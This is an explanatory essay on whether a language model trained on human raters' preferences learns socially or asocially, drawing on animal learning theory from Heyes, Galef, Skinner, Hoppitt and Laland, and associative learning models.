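# Social and asocial learning: how reward from human raters should be classified

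## The question and the basic terms of learning theory

Researchers who study animal behaviour divide learning into social learning, which other individuals influence, and asocial learning, which they do not. Most textbook cases are easy to classify. A rat that smells an unfamiliar food on another rat's breath, and afterwards eats more of that food, has learned socially. A rat alone in a cage that bumps into a lever, gets a food pellet and then keeps pressing the lever has learned asocially. Learning from rewards given by another individual is harder to classify. A dog that learns to sit for a biscuit does so by trying various actions, not by copying its owner, but the owner decides which action to reward.

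Language models, the programs behind chatbots, go through similar training. People called raters compare a model's answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and then scores new answers in the raters' place. Training then adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

After training on human raters' scores, the model answers differently, in ways that follow the raters' preferences. It could be described as having learned from the raters, or as having learned by its own trial and error, with a reward that happens to come from people. No rater had to write a good answer for the model to imitate, and nobody could work out a better answer from a low score alone, which suggests trial and error. But raters with different tastes would have produced a different model, which suggests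 that it learned from them. Which description is right depends on the criterion for social learning, and the researchers who have proposed criteria do not agree on one. They do largely share an older vocabulary for learning in general, which psychologists developed mostly by studying animals kept alone in laboratory cages.

### What counts as learning

*Social Learning in Animals*, a review by the psychologist Celia Heyes (1994), sets out the basic terms of learning theory. Heyes uses the psychologist Robert Rescorla's definition of learning, in which an animal learns when a specific experience changes it in a way that an observer can later detect in its behaviour. A tadpole that grows legs has changed but has not learned, because no specific experience caused the change.

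Because there is a gap between the two times, an influence counts as learning only if it outlasts its cause. Rats, for example, prefer foods that other rats have marked with scent. If they ate more of a marked food only while the scent was there, the marks would have influenced them, but Heyes would not count this as learning.

Rescorla and Heyes were writing about animals, but this definition of learning extends without much trouble to a language model trained on ratings. The scores arrive during training, and the change they produce is still present in the model's answers months later, when no one is rating them.

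### Three types of experience

Psychologists classify learning by the type of experience that produces it. Heyes illustrates the types with a frog sitting among reeds. If the frog only hears a rustling sound, it experiences a single stimulus. If it hears the rustling and sees a predator appear with it, it experiences a relation between two stimuli. Learning from such a relation is called Pavlovian conditioning, after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at a bell he rang before feeding them. If the frog hops from one place to another and finds prey within reach, it experiences a relation between its own action (the response) and what follows (the reinforcer). Psychologists call learning from this relation instrumental or operant learning, though "response-reinforcer learning" is more descriptive.

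Each type of experience can affect behaviour in more than one way. A frog that has heard a lot of rustling may turn its head at the sound less than before (habituation) or more (sensitisation). Sometimes the effect does not appear until the frog has something else to learn. If nothing important has followed rustling in the past, the frog may be slow to connect the sound with a predator once the two occur together. Psychologists call this slower learning latent inhibition.

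Relations between events can interfere with each other in the same hidden way. Heyes imagines one frog that sees ripples on a pool just before a predator arrives, and another that sees the ripples and hears rustling at the same time. The second frog will probably react less to ripples later, because part of what it learned was about the rustling. A frog that had learned to associate rustling with the predator before the ripples appeared will react to ripples least of all. Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, a module in an online psychology textbook, gives the usual explanation for this last effect, known as blocking. Animals learn from surprise, a mismatch between what happens and what they expected, and a frog that hears the familiar rustling already expects the predator. Most of the same rules hold for rewards that follow an animal's own actions.

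This scheme is useful for disputed cases because an experimenter can see and arrange the type of experience without first settling what goes on inside the frog, or inside a neural network. Heyes did not discuss language models, but her categories apply fairly directly. The answer is the response, the score is what follows it, and training on ratings is response-reinforcer learning.

That places the case within learning theory but does not answer the main question, because the definition of response-reinforcer learning does not specify where the reinforcer comes from. If a zookeeper dropped a fly in front of the frog every time it hopped, the frog would still experience a response followed by a reinforcer, as it would in the wild.

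### Reinforcers and punishers

In the standard laboratory case, a rat exploring its cage presses a lever by accident and a food pellet drops. After a few repetitions, the rat presses the lever on purpose. Edward Thorndike, who first studied this kind of learning, called consequences that encourage an action "satisfying" and those that discourage it "unsatisfying". B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who made the lever box famous, wanted terms that did not depend on an animal's feelings. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, he defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that increases the probability of the response before it, and a punisher as a stimulus that decreases it.

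These terms are defined by effect. A sweet meant as a reward is not a reinforcer if it doesn't change the child's behaviour, but even a scolding is one if the attention makes the child repeat the prank. A rater's judgment is therefore a reinforcer whenever it makes the judged answer more probable, whether or not the rater meant to teach anything.

Heyes uses the word "reinforcer" more loosely than Skinner did. For her, it is any stimulus that is related to the response, including an unpleasant one. She distinguishes four cases by whether the stimulus is attractive or aversive and whether the response produces or prevents it.

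| | Attractive event, such as food | Aversive event, such as a predator |
|---|---|---|
| The response brings the event on | Reward: the response becomes more likely | Punishment: the response becomes less likely |
| The response keeps the event away | Omission: the response becomes less likely | Avoidance: the response becomes more likely |

Omission is the easiest of these to overlook because nothing is delivered. If a parent usually smiles at something a child does and this time does not, the child may still stop doing it.

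It is tempting to think of reinforcement as a blunt process that stamps actions in and gives the learner no knowledge. Thorndike saw it that way. A later experiment that Noba describes counts against him. Researchers trained rats to press two levers, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. Away from the levers, they then made the sugar solution go with illness, so that the rats came to dislike it. Back in the box, with neither lever delivering anything, the rats avoided the one that used to give sugar. They could do this only because they had learned which lever produced what, and could combine that with what they had since found out about sugar. (Rats with months of practice behave differently. They go on pressing the sugar lever out of habit, even though the sugar now makes them sick.)

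An animal can acquire information by trial and error, as the rat at the lever does about its cage. The question about raters is therefore whether a learner whose reward comes from a person acquires information *from that person* or only learns about surroundings that include a person. Asking whether the learner "acquires information" or "learns by trial and error" is a bad way to put the question, because an animal can do both at once.

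### Shaping

Shaping is a way to teach behaviour that an animal would never produce by chance. Any rat will eventually lean on a lever, but a pigeon will never bowl by accident, so a trainer can't wait for the complete behaviour before giving a reward. Instead, the trainer rewards rough approximations to the target behaviour and demands closer ones as the animal improves.

In a 1951 magazine article on how to teach animals, Skinner explained how to shape a dog's behaviour so that it raises its head and turns to the right. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and gives a reward immediately whenever the dog's head happens to rise above it. Soon the head rises above the line more often. The trainer then chooses a slightly higher line and rewards only movements that reach above that one. When the dog is holding its head much higher than usual, the trainer starts to favour any clockwise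 turn, until the dog does something like a dance step. Skinner thought a single session should be enough.

Skinner had probably never tried shaping on a dog, according to Peterson (2001) in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, a history of the method. A sceptical writer for the American magazine *LOOK* brought him a young Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. Skinner first paired the flash of the photographer's lamp with small cubes of beef until the flash itself worked as a reward, which psychologists call a conditioned reinforcer. He then flashed the lamp for higher and higher jumps, giving Agnes meat after each flash, and within twenty minutes she was running up the wall. Peterson adds that Dalmatians jump a great deal anyway, and that Skinner may have unintentionally given Agnes a target as well as a reward. Skinner had taped stripes to the wall to judge the height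 of each jump, and in the photographs she seems to be jumping at them.

Peterson's history describes a change in how Skinner delivered rewards that bears on human raters. Before 1943, an apparatus delivered all his rewards. Skinner built and adjusted the equipment by hand, but once a rat was in the box, the machinery determined whether a press earned food. Then, in a Minneapolis flour mill, he and two students shaped a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball into toy pins, and a person judged each movement as it happened. Skinner remembered this for the rest of his life as a moment of illumination, which Peterson thinks was because of what it suggested to him about social behaviour, especially human speech.

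A person arranged the reward in both set-ups. In the lever box, that person set a rule in advance and left. With the pigeon, three people watched the bird and responded to what it did. The bird made every movement itself, but the trainers had planned the game of bowling before the bird did any part of it. Response-reinforcer learning is defined the same way in both cases, so if this difference affects whether the learning is social, the criterion has to come from outside that definition.

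### Why "asocial" and not "individual"

Many authors call learning without social influence "individual learning". Heyes objects that individuals do the learning in every case. A monkey that learns to fear snakes by watching another monkey panic is also an individual changed by its own experience. Heyes therefore uses the term "asocial learning" for learning that involves no social interaction.

When reward comes from other people, the choice between "individual" and "asocial" can affect the answer. "Individual" draws attention to the learner, who does seem to be alone when working through a series of attempts. "Asocial" draws attention to whether anybody else took part. An example from Noba shows how far the two can differ. Someone who tends to pick clothes that others have complimented has, by the module's account, learned through operant conditioning, which it treats as largely distinct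 from learning by watching other people. Compliments are clearly social, but the module puts them in the same category as food pellets because it classifies learning by type of experience. On Heyes's broad wording, under which interaction with another animal is enough to make learning social, the wearer has arguably learned socially.

### What depends on the answer

Researchers who study cultural evolution commonly define culture as information that individuals acquire from one another by social learning. If training on ratings is social learning, a model that has picked up its raters' manners and opinions may have received some of their culture. If the training is asocial, the model has adapted to an environment that contains people, as city pigeons have, and the process is not cultural transmission.

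Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose 1985 models helped found the field, leaned towards the second answer. They treated reinforcement only as a form of individual learning and contrasted it with cultural learning. They reasoned that evolution should favour learning from others where learning alone is difficult or dangerous. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* disputes their classification, arguing that approval and disapproval make learning by reinforcement easier and safer. A child who eats a poisonous mushroom can die, but a scolding can teach the child to avoid it with only brief upset. A farmer whose crop fails cannot tell whether the seed, soil, weather or technique was to blame, but a knowledgeable neighbour can frown at the technique while the farmer is still using it.

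The mushroom example is the stronger of the two. The scolded child learns through punishment, in Skinner's sense, without ever encountering the poison, yet what the child learns reflects something the parent knew about mushrooms. If that is possible, reinforcement and transmission from one person to another are not mutually exclusive, and Boyd and Richerson's contrast leaves out a case that belongs on both sides. The essay explains how norms could have spread in early human groups but offers no experiment to show that they spread that way. The explanation also depends on the two parties' interests being at least roughly aligned, as its author accepts, since a neighbour might frown at good technique out of rivalry.

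The classification also matters for identifying where new information comes from. Laland (2004) points out that a population cannot rely on social learning alone. Some members must sample the environment directly at least some of the time, or the others will have nothing up to date to learn from them. Laland was not writing about raters, and his distinction fits them awkwardly. A model in training does sample, since it produces answers and receives scores for them, and it may produce an answer that no rater would have thought of. But it samples people's judgment, so asking whether it is a producer or a receiver of information is the same as asking whether its learning is asocial or social.

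Heyes (2017), in *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, reserves the term "cultural learning" for social learning that uses psychological mechanisms specialised for cultural inheritance, whether that specialisation came from genes or culture. By this definition, a learner can learn socially from a rater without learning culturally.

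## How Heyes, Galef, and Hoppitt and Laland define social learning

Researchers define "social learning" more broadly or more narrowly depending on what they study. Some use the term for any learning influenced by another animal, and others only for cases in which a behaviour passes from one animal to another. Most who wrote the definitions were thinking of animals that watch each other or find what others have left behind, so applying the definitions to an animal that rewards another takes some interpretation.

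### Learning "influenced by" another animal

Most authors start from the definition on the first page of Heyes's 1994 review, which describes social learning as learning "influenced by observation of, or interaction with, another animal" or its products. She credits a 1984 book on primates by Hilary Box and a 1988 chapter by Bennett Galef, a psychologist at McMaster University known for his work on what rats learn from each other about food. The other animal usually belongs to the same species, but it doesn't have to. It also doesn't have to be present, because its products include scent marks and holes it has dug.

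Heyes's definition is very broad. The other animal does not have to perform the behaviour that the learner acquires, know anything useful, or intend anything. This breadth suited her review, in which she wanted to take everything her colleagues already called social learning and reclassify it by type of experience.

One limit on what Heyes counts as social learning comes from her definition of learning, which requires an influence to outlast its cause. In 1941 the psychologists Neal Miller and John Dollard let rats choose between two arms of a T-shaped maze just after another rat, the leader, had chosen. A rat that took the leader's arm got a reward, and over many trials the rats came to follow. Psychologists usually list this as a type of social learning called matched-dependent behaviour. Heyes does not think it is social learning, because Miller and Dollard observed the effect only while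 a leader was present. She does accept a 1957 sequel, in which a red light shone in whichever arm the leader entered. When the experimenter later took the leaders away, the rats kept choosing the arm with the red light, so they could use what they had learned by following without a leader.

Heyes's decision also bears on reward, though she does not say so. Miller and Dollard's rats learned to follow because the experimenters rewarded following, and this learning lasted from one trial to the next. If a reward from any other animal made learning social, this would be social learning from the experimenters. Heyes evidently does not count the experimenter as a party to the interaction, and hardly anyone else does. Lever boxes are human products, so if "its products" included laboratory equipment, every rat that learned to press a lever would be a social learner.

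### From "influenced" to "facilitated"

In 2013 the biologists William Hoppitt and Kevin Laland replaced "influenced" with "facilitated" in the definition. They define social learning as learning that is facilitated by observing another individual, or by interacting with it or its products. They made the change because "influenced" also covers cases where another animal's presence hinders learning, which they prefer to call social inhibition.

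Whether learning counts as social can depend on whether the definition says "influenced" or "facilitated". Heyes describes an experiment in which Guy Beauchamp and Alex Kacelnik put untrained zebra finches in a chamber where a light came on and food then arrived in a tray. Some finches had a partner that knew the signal and went to the tray as soon as it saw the light. Others had a partner whose movements didn't predict when food would come. When the light came on in later tests, finches from the first group approached the tray less than the others did, even when they were alone. They had probably relied on the partner as their signal and so learned less about the light. The partner influenced their learning about the light but did not facilitate it, so under Hoppitt and Laland's definition, only what the finches learned about the partner could count as social learning.

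The new wording is still broad. Hoppitt and Laland considered requiring that the learner end up behaving like the other animal, but this would have excluded an animal that learns what not to do by watching another make a mistake. They prefer to keep the category broad and ask how a case is social rather than whether it is. This is sensible advice for someone studying birds at a feeder, but it is less helpful for classifying reward from another individual, because almost any such reward helps the learner learn something and so falls inside the category.

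Kendal's handbook chapter *Social Learning and Teaching Overview* confuses the two wordings. It quotes the version with "facilitated" but credits it to Heyes in 1994, citing the page on which Heyes wrote "influenced". The mistake does no harm to the chapter, but a reader who relied on the quotation would think that Heyes had excluded the finches.

### Social transmission

Galef needed a narrower concept because he was trying to explain why a population's behaviour often stays much the same from one generation to the next. In *Social Transmission of Acquired Behavior*, Galef (1976) gives three possible reasons. The animals may inherit a disposition to behave that way. Each generation may meet the same physical surroundings and learn the same things from them. Or the behaviour may pass from individual to individual, which he calls social transmission. This interested him as an alternative to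 genetic inheritance. What an animal learns for itself normally dies with it, even if its offspring inherit the genes that helped it learn, but with social transmission a population can keep what one of its members has learned.

This purpose explains the conditions Galef had set a year earlier in *The social transmission of acquired behavior* (1975). The interaction must make the animals' behaviour more alike, and the change must last after the interaction ends. The interaction must also be sufficient but not necessary to produce the behaviour, so that an animal could have acquired it another way. When Galef restated the idea in 1988, he kept the first two conditions. An influence that left animals no more alike would not help to explain why a population stays the same.

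The conditions in Galef's definition restrict the outcome but hardly restrict how it comes about. He thought that in most cases one animal brings another into a situation where the second is already disposed to respond in a particular way. Young wild rats come to share the food preferences of their colony's adults, and his definition doesn't require them to do so by imitation.

Hoppitt and Laland define social transmission similarly but more exactly. It occurs when one individual, A, has acquired a behavioural trait, and that acquisition has a lasting positive effect on the rate at which another individual, B, acquires or performs the same trait. A can exert this effect by performing the trait or through "some other behavior associated with" it.

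That last phrase matters a good deal for reward. Hoppitt and Laland included it to cover cases like recipes. A chef who gets a recipe from another chef may learn the dish without ever seeing the other chef cook it, and it may make no difference how often the other chef has cooked it. A does not have to be present either. For example, British tits learned to open milk bottles partly by coming across bottles that other tits had opened.

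"Rate" is used here as in statistics on how long machine parts last. If each animal in a large group has a learning rate of 0.5 per hour, the average time to learn is 1/0.5, or two hours. Hoppitt and Laland chose a rate because animals that learn alone may all eventually learn, but later. An experimenter who counted only how many animals had learned by the last day might conclude that the demonstrators had made no difference.

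The same approach works when animals can do something in two ways and each sticks to the one it learns first. Suppose birds can open a feeder by lifting or sliding its lid. The probability that a bird becomes a lifter is its rate of learning to lift divided by the sum of its rates for lifting and sliding. If both rates are 0.5 per hour, the probability is 0.5/1.0, or one half. If living beside a practised lifter raises the bird's rate for lifting to 1.5, the probability is 1.5/2.0, or three quarters. An experimenter can therefore detect transmission even when every bird would have opened the feeder anyway.

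Hoppitt and Laland also distinguish acquiring a trait from performing it. An animal with a demonstrator may learn to do something sooner than others without doing it more often afterwards. An animal may also do something more often without having learned it sooner, as one would expect when somebody rewards it for something it could already do.

### When the meaning shifts

Hoppitt and Laland kept the broad sense of "social learning" partly because it was well established, but they worried that people might confuse it with a narrower sense. In 2010, for example, the primatologists Elizabeth Lonsdorf and Kristin Bonnie applied the term only where seeing another individual perform a behaviour causes the observer to learn that behaviour, which is close to what Hoppitt and Laland call transmission. Many biologists have the narrow sense in mind when they define culture by differences between groups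 that result from social learning. Someone could show that a species learns socially in the broad sense and conclude that it has culture, even though this definition requires social learning in the narrow sense.

The same mistake is easy to make about language models. Raters' judgments influence what a model learns, so its learning is social in the broad sense, which requires only influence. This doesn't establish that the model has acquired its raters' culture, though it may have. If culture is what individuals acquire by social learning, then "social learning" must have a narrower sense, in which the model acquires something that the raters had.

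Hoppitt and Laland note that "asocial" is similarly ambiguous. When they contrast it with social transmission, they mean only that the animal did not get the trait by transmission, though other animals may still have affected the learning. The same case can therefore be social learning on their broad definition and "asocial" in this sense, which differs from Heyes's.

By the end of the twentieth century, research on social learning had a standard vocabulary. In *Imitation and local enhancement* (2013), Galef conceded that this vocabulary had made research and communication easier, but he had come to think that it had also "unnecessarily restricted research". He thought Edward Thorndike's old definition of imitation, learning to do an act from seeing it done, had narrowed what researchers looked for. He also objected to how they used labels such as local enhancement, the name for what happens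 when one animal's activity draws another's attention to a place. In his view, researchers had become good at applying these labels and had mistaken this for understanding, when they knew almost nothing about how the processes develop or what happens in the brain.

Galef (2015), in *Laboratory studies of imitation/field studies of tradition*, traces the first problem through a century of experiments. Thorndike wanted to know whether animals can act on an idea, either of an act or of its result, but for decades his successors studied only ideas of acts. Their standard test became the two-action method, in which an animal watches another get food with, for example, its foot or its beak, and the experimenter checks whether the observer then uses the same one. Because these animals could already make both movements, the method reveals little about how a chimpanzee learns to fish for termites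 with a stalk, which it would be unlikely to do without help from others. Geza Teleki watched chimpanzees do this for months, but could not do it himself without weeks of trial and error.

Galef's complaint may partly explain why reward from others has no settled place in the vocabulary, though he was not writing about such reward. Researchers who want to know whether an animal can imitate vary what it sees and treat the reward as a fixed part of the experimental setup.

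Fragaszy and Crast (2010), in *Monkeys and Prosimians*, raise a more radical objection to separating social from asocial learning. They hold that learning always results from physical, social and individual factors acting on each other over time, so nobody can divide it into a part that others influenced and a part that they did not. They seem right that learning can't be split into portions, and it would be pointless to ask what percentage of the skill Teleki gained at the termite mound came from the chimpanzees. But they also think researchers can look for social contributions to what an animal ends up doing, and the definitions above require only that.

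### What Heyes's texts imply about reward from another individual

Heyes does not discuss raters, so any application of her work to them is an inference, and different passages lead to different answers.

The broad definition of 1994 gives the simplest answer. The learning is social, because rewarding another individual is a way of interacting with it.

The same review gives a different impression eighteen pages later, where Heyes proposes a definition of observational learning. She treats it as response-reinforcer learning in which the learner watches somebody else respond and sees what follows. It differs from the asocial kind, she writes, because "it is the demonstrator, not the learner, who makes the response". An experiment she ran with colleagues shows how broad this definition is. They first trained rats to push a joystick in one direction for food. Each rat then watched another rat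 that pushed the joystick in the same direction without being fed, pushed it in the opposite direction without being fed, or just sat there. Afterwards the trained rats could push the joystick again, but they no longer got food for it. Rats that had seen unrewarded pushes in their own trained direction made the fewest pushes in that direction, and rats that had watched an idle rat made the most. A rat that watches another go unrewarded can apparently learn that the same action will no longer earn it food.

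A learner rewarded by another individual has to make the response itself, so by Heyes's sentence about the demonstrator it learns asocially, whoever supplies the reward. This reading is open to some doubt, because Heyes was explaining what is special about observational learning and did not say that response-reinforcer learning could be social in no other way. But her scheme has no other place for this case, since her two remaining categories of social learning are for animals that encounter a single stimulus, or a relation between two stimuli, because of what another animal does. Learning from another individual's rewards therefore fits her definition of social learning but none of her types.

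The older category of copying comes closest to learning from human raters. In the traditional account, as Heyes reports it, a bird that hears a song or a human word produces bits of it by chance, and reward makes those bits more frequent. The bird may find them rewarding in themselves, or a person may reward the sounds closest to the original. In the second case, only the person has to notice the resemblance. Selective reward from a person was a recognised part of one kind of social learning, but the bird also heard the sound it was learning. If only the person knew the sound and the bird never heard it, the bird would be in much the same position as a language model in training.

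Heyes gives a third answer in a footnote to *What's Social About Social Learning?* (2012). She repeats the broad definition but separates teaching, signalling and communication from social learning, because in those cases the demonstrator's behaviour "is adapted or intended to communicate information to the observer". In this usage, an animal learns socially when it learns from another animal whose behaviour is neither adapted nor intended to inform it. Learning that depends on language or other symbols is therefore neither social nor asocial.

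The footnote describes a common usage. Kendal notes that "social learning" can be an umbrella term that includes teaching, but that people who study other animals use it to mean learning from information that others give off inadvertently. Hoppitt and Laland disagree, at least about transmission. Their examples include meerkats that give pups disabled prey to practise on, which biologists commonly regard as teaching.

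If the exclusion applies to rewards, the classification depends on why the rewarder gives them. Someone who rewards an animal in order to train it is teaching, and the animal counts as neither a social nor an asocial learner. If the reward is given for any other reason, the animal may still count as a social learner. Two animals could therefore have the same experience and be classified differently. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain the rewarder's behavior, but odd in an article whose main argument is about the learner, and in particular whether animals use the same mechanisms to learn from each other as they use to learn alone.

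The footnote also gives "trial-and-error learning" as one of the usual names for learning that other individuals do not influence. A dog that learns by trial and error what its owner will reward fits both the social and the asocial category, because the owner influences what it learns.

Later in the article, Heyes says that social learning is social because another individual plays some part in supplying the information the learner learns. On this view, who performs the response matters only if it affects where the information comes from.

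### Personal and social information

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals to survive and breed, had already developed this approach. In a 2004 review, Étienne Danchin and colleagues distinguished personal information, which an animal gets through its own interactions with its surroundings, from social information, which it gets from other animals. Some social information comes from signals that evolved to inform, such as alarm calls, but much of it comes from cues that animals give off unintentionally. A starling collects personal information about a lawn when it probes for grubs, and social information when it watches how well another starling is doing there.

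In 2005, Sasha Dall and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. They analyse information with statistical decision theory, in which an animal becomes better informed as it becomes less uncertain about something that affects what it should do. Some events can then give an animal much more information than others. For example, an animal might be able to make four movements, exactly one of which brings food. If the first movement it tries brings food, it has no uncertainty left about which one works. If not, it has ruled out one movement and still has three to choose from.

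Reward from another individual is hard to classify as either personal or social information. The learner gets the information by acting and seeing what happens, as the starling does when it probes the lawn, but the learner is probing another animal's behaviour. Asking what the information is about helps to classify it. A dog that learns that its owner will give it a biscuit for sitting has learned something about its owner. It is less clear whether the child scolded over a poisonous mushroom has learned something about mushrooms or only about its parent.

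### A bird that gets seeds for turning left

An invented case makes these approaches easier to compare. Two birds live in adjoining cages. Whenever the first bird turns left, the second pushes a seed through the bars. After a few days the first bird turns left much more often than before, and it continues to do so for some time after a keeper removes the second. The second bird has never learned to turn left and does so no more often than any other bird.

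The table lists five tests drawn from the texts above. The names of the tests are not the authors' own. None of the authors has classified a case quite like this one, so the answers come from applying their wording to it.

| Test | Condition | Result for the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction criterion | Interaction with another individual or its products influenced the learning | Social |
| Performer criterion | Someone other than the learner performed the response that it learned | Not social |
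| Transmission criterion | Another individual's prior acquisition of the trait lastingly raised the rate at which the learner acquires or performs it | Not transmitted |
| Exclusion of teaching | The other individual's behaviour was not adapted or intended to inform the learner | Depends on why the neighbour gives seeds |
| Passage of information | The other individual supplied information that the learner acquired | Yes about the neighbour, uncertain about anything else |

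The bird meets the interaction criterion on either wording, since it would not have learned to turn left without the seeds. The result would depend on the wording if the neighbour pushed seeds through at random. The bird might then take longer to notice which of its own movements opened a feeder in its cage, in which case the neighbour would have influenced its learning without facilitating it.

The performer criterion gives the opposite result because the bird does all the turning. The result would change if the bird had instead watched its neighbour turn left and get a seed from the keeper. The criterion is harder to apply in some other cases. Galef recounts that Thorndike, besides letting animals watch each other, tried what he called "putting through". He moved an animal's limb so that it pulled a string or pressed a treadle, then let the animal have the reward. The animals learned no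 faster this way. If they had, it would have been hard to say who had performed the response, because Thorndike had moved the animal's limb.

The example fails to count as transmission only because of the neighbour's history. If the neighbour had given seeds for left turns because it had itself learned to turn left, its habit would have raised the other bird's rate of turning left through "some other behavior associated with" turning, namely pushing seeds through the bars. This would satisfy Hoppitt and Laland's definition even if the bird had never seen its neighbour turn. An experimenter could test for this by training some neighbours to turn left and others to turn right. If each neighbour then rewarded turns like its own, and the birds next door came to differ in the same way, the habit would have passed between cages through seeds alone. The habit would not have passed if all the neighbours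 rewarded left turns regardless of their own training.

Galef's definition can give a different answer from Hoppitt and Laland's. If two birds with no preference for either side began rewarding each other's left turns, both might end up turning left. They would have become more alike, and the likeness might last after they were separated, as Galef requires. But Hoppitt and Laland require that one animal acquire the behavior before passing it on, and neither bird had the habit to begin with.

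Whether the exclusion of teaching applies depends on why the neighbour gives the seeds, even if the bird gets the same seeds in each case. If the neighbour is a parent, from a species whose young survive better when their parents reward useful movements, then it is teaching, and by Heyes's footnote the bird's learning is neither social nor asocial. If the neighbour gives seeds because it likes the bright patch on the bird's right wing, which it sees best when the bird turns left, then it is not teaching, and the learning can be social.

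The bird does get information about its neighbour, because it learns that the neighbour gives it seeds for left turns. It could learn the same thing about a feeder, so this does not distinguish the neighbour from a piece of equipment. But suppose that the neighbour rewards left turns because a hawk often perches to the right of the cages, where only the neighbour can see it. The bird then learns to keep away from the hawk's side because of something its neighbour knew. It is still as uncertain about hawks as it was before, so by Dall and colleagues' measure it has learned nothing about them. The bird could not work out where the hawk perches, although someone who knew the neighbour's habits could do so by watching the bird.

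## Whether social learning has its own mechanism

Classifying training on ratings by its algorithm seems quicker than choosing between these tests. The training uses a reinforcement algorithm, which makes a response more likely when a high reward follows it. The same kind of algorithm describes how a rat learns alone in a lever box, which is asocial learning. One might conclude that the language model also learns asocially.

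Evidence that an animal learned by reinforcement rules out social learning only if animals learn from each other by a mechanism other than ordinary reinforcement. Many researchers have assumed, usually without saying so, that social learning has its own mechanism, but Heyes argues that it does not.

### Matching the types of learning

In 1994 Heyes matched three traditional categories of social learning to the three types of experience that learning theorists use to classify asocial learning.

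| Type of experience | Asocial learning | Social learning | Example of the social type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single stimulus | Habituation or sensitisation | Stimulus enhancement | A monkey sees another monkey handle one object among many, and later touches that object more than the rest |
| A relation between two stimuli | Pavlovian conditioning | Observational conditioning | A monkey sees a snake and a frightened monkey together, and later avoids snakes |
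| A relation between a response and a stimulus | Response-reinforcer learning | Observational learning | A guest sees the host close a cabinet door with a foot, and later does the same |

In each social case, another animal's behaviour gives the learner a type of experience it could have had alone. Animals can even learn from each other, as they can by themselves, that one event means another will *not* happen. For example, monkeys that have watched another monkey find no food under one of two objects tend to look under the other.

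Heyes compares this to an American in Britain who wonders whether an "aubergine" is an eggplant. If both came in the same three varieties, the visitor would be more confident that they were the same vegetable. The match is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests, because almost any experience consists of a single event or a relation between events, so two different mechanisms could both fit the table. Heyes accepts that her inference holds only to the extent that similar conditions of learning indicate similar mechanisms.

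### Evidence that the mechanism is shared

If social and asocial learning had separate mechanisms that evolved independently, a species good at one would be no more likely to be good at the other. Heyes cites a 2011 study in which Simon Reader and colleagues tested this in 62 primate species. They searched four leading primate journals for papers published between 1925 and 2000 and used the reports to estimate how much each species learned socially and how much it innovated. The two estimates were strongly correlated, even after the researchers allowed for body mass, brain volume, shared ancestry and how much scientists had studied each species.

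Two separate mechanisms could still have evolved together, so Heyes also compares individuals of the same species. Male zebra finches learn their songs by listening to other males. In one study, males with more elements in their songs needed fewer trials to learn on their own how to flip the lid off a food well. In another, pigeons that were quick to learn how to unstop a test tube from watching another pigeon were also quick to work out alone how to get into a seed box. This held after the researchers allowed for sex, dominance rank and fear of new things. Heyes thinks such correlations favour a single mechanism, though good health might also make a bird better at both tasks.

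Solitary animals provide a different kind of evidence, because natural selection would have had little opportunity to give them a special mechanism for learning from others. Anna Wilkinson and colleagues tested whether solitary red-footed tortoises could learn to walk around a fence to reach food by watching another tortoise do it. None of the four tortoises that tried it alone succeeded, but all four that first watched a trained tortoise made the detour, usually turning right as it had. The sample was small, and Heyes would like to know more about how much contact these tortoises had had with others.

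A more specific test is whether social learning shows the side effects of ordinary associative learning, such as blocking, in which a familiar signal interferes with learning about a new one. Galef and Paula Durlach looked for blocking in rats that learn food preferences from each other's breath. They let some rats meet a demonstrator that had eaten marjoram-flavoured food. The next day these rats smelled both marjoram and cinnamon on other rats' breath, and the researchers then measured how much cinnamon food they ate. The first meeting made no difference. But Ray did find blocking in a 1997 follow-up that used five earlier meetings instead of one. Blocking would be surprising in a separate social mechanism, so this result supports Heyes more directly than the correlations do.

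### What can still be special about social learning

Heyes distinguishes the mechanisms that store information from the input mechanisms that supply it, which are perceptual, attentional and motivational. She compares storage to digestion and input to eating, since animals may differ in how they grasp and chew their food but digest it in the same way. In her view, learning becomes distinctively social only when evolution or experience has tuned an animal's input mechanisms to other individuals.

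This would explain why some species seem to specialise in learning from others. Pinyon jays, which are very social, learned to uncover food wells better when they had watched another jay than when they learned alone. Clark's nutcrackers, which are less social, did no better after watching. The jays may simply pay more attention to other birds.

Experience can have a similar effect. Zenaida doves from a colony where doves feed peacefully together learned the location of food more readily from other doves than from grackles, a different species. Doves from a colony where they compete with each other but feed alongside grackles learned more readily from grackles. The two colonies were not genetically distinct, so the doves had probably learned which birds to watch.

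### A model that learns only by association

Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019), in *Social learning through associative processes*, built a computer model to see how much social learning ordinary association could produce. The simulated animal keeps a value for each response it might make to each stimulus, written v(S→B) for behaviour B in response to stimulus S. When the response leads to a new stimulus S′, the value changes by

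Δv(S→B) = α[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of the new stimulus, w(S′) is the value the animal has learned to give it, and α is the learning rate, here 0.1. If a reward has an inborn value of 25 and no learned value, the first rewarded response raises v from 0 to 2.5. The second raises it to 4.75, and with further rewards it approaches 25. A similar equation updates w, so a stimulus that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding too.

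The animal usually chooses responses with higher values but sometimes tries others. The probability of choosing a response with value v is proportional to e raised to the power of βv, where β controls how strongly the animal favours high values. With β set to 1, an animal choosing between responses worth 2.5 and 0 picks the better one about 92% of the time.

These equations treat other animals like any other stimulus. Suppose a young gull tends to approach older gulls but ignores an unfamiliar food. If it joins an older gull at the food and eats, some of the credit for the reward goes to the food, and the young gull becomes more likely to approach the food when alone. In the simulation, even learners that met an experienced animal on only 20% of their encounters with the food learned to approach it sooner than learners that were always alone.

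Being with others helps an animal even more when it has to perform several actions before it gets a reward. With ten possible behaviours and three steps, an animal choosing at random would need an average of 10³, or 1,000, attempts to find the reward for the first time. Other animals can shorten the search by drawing the animal to a place where it has only the last step left to discover.

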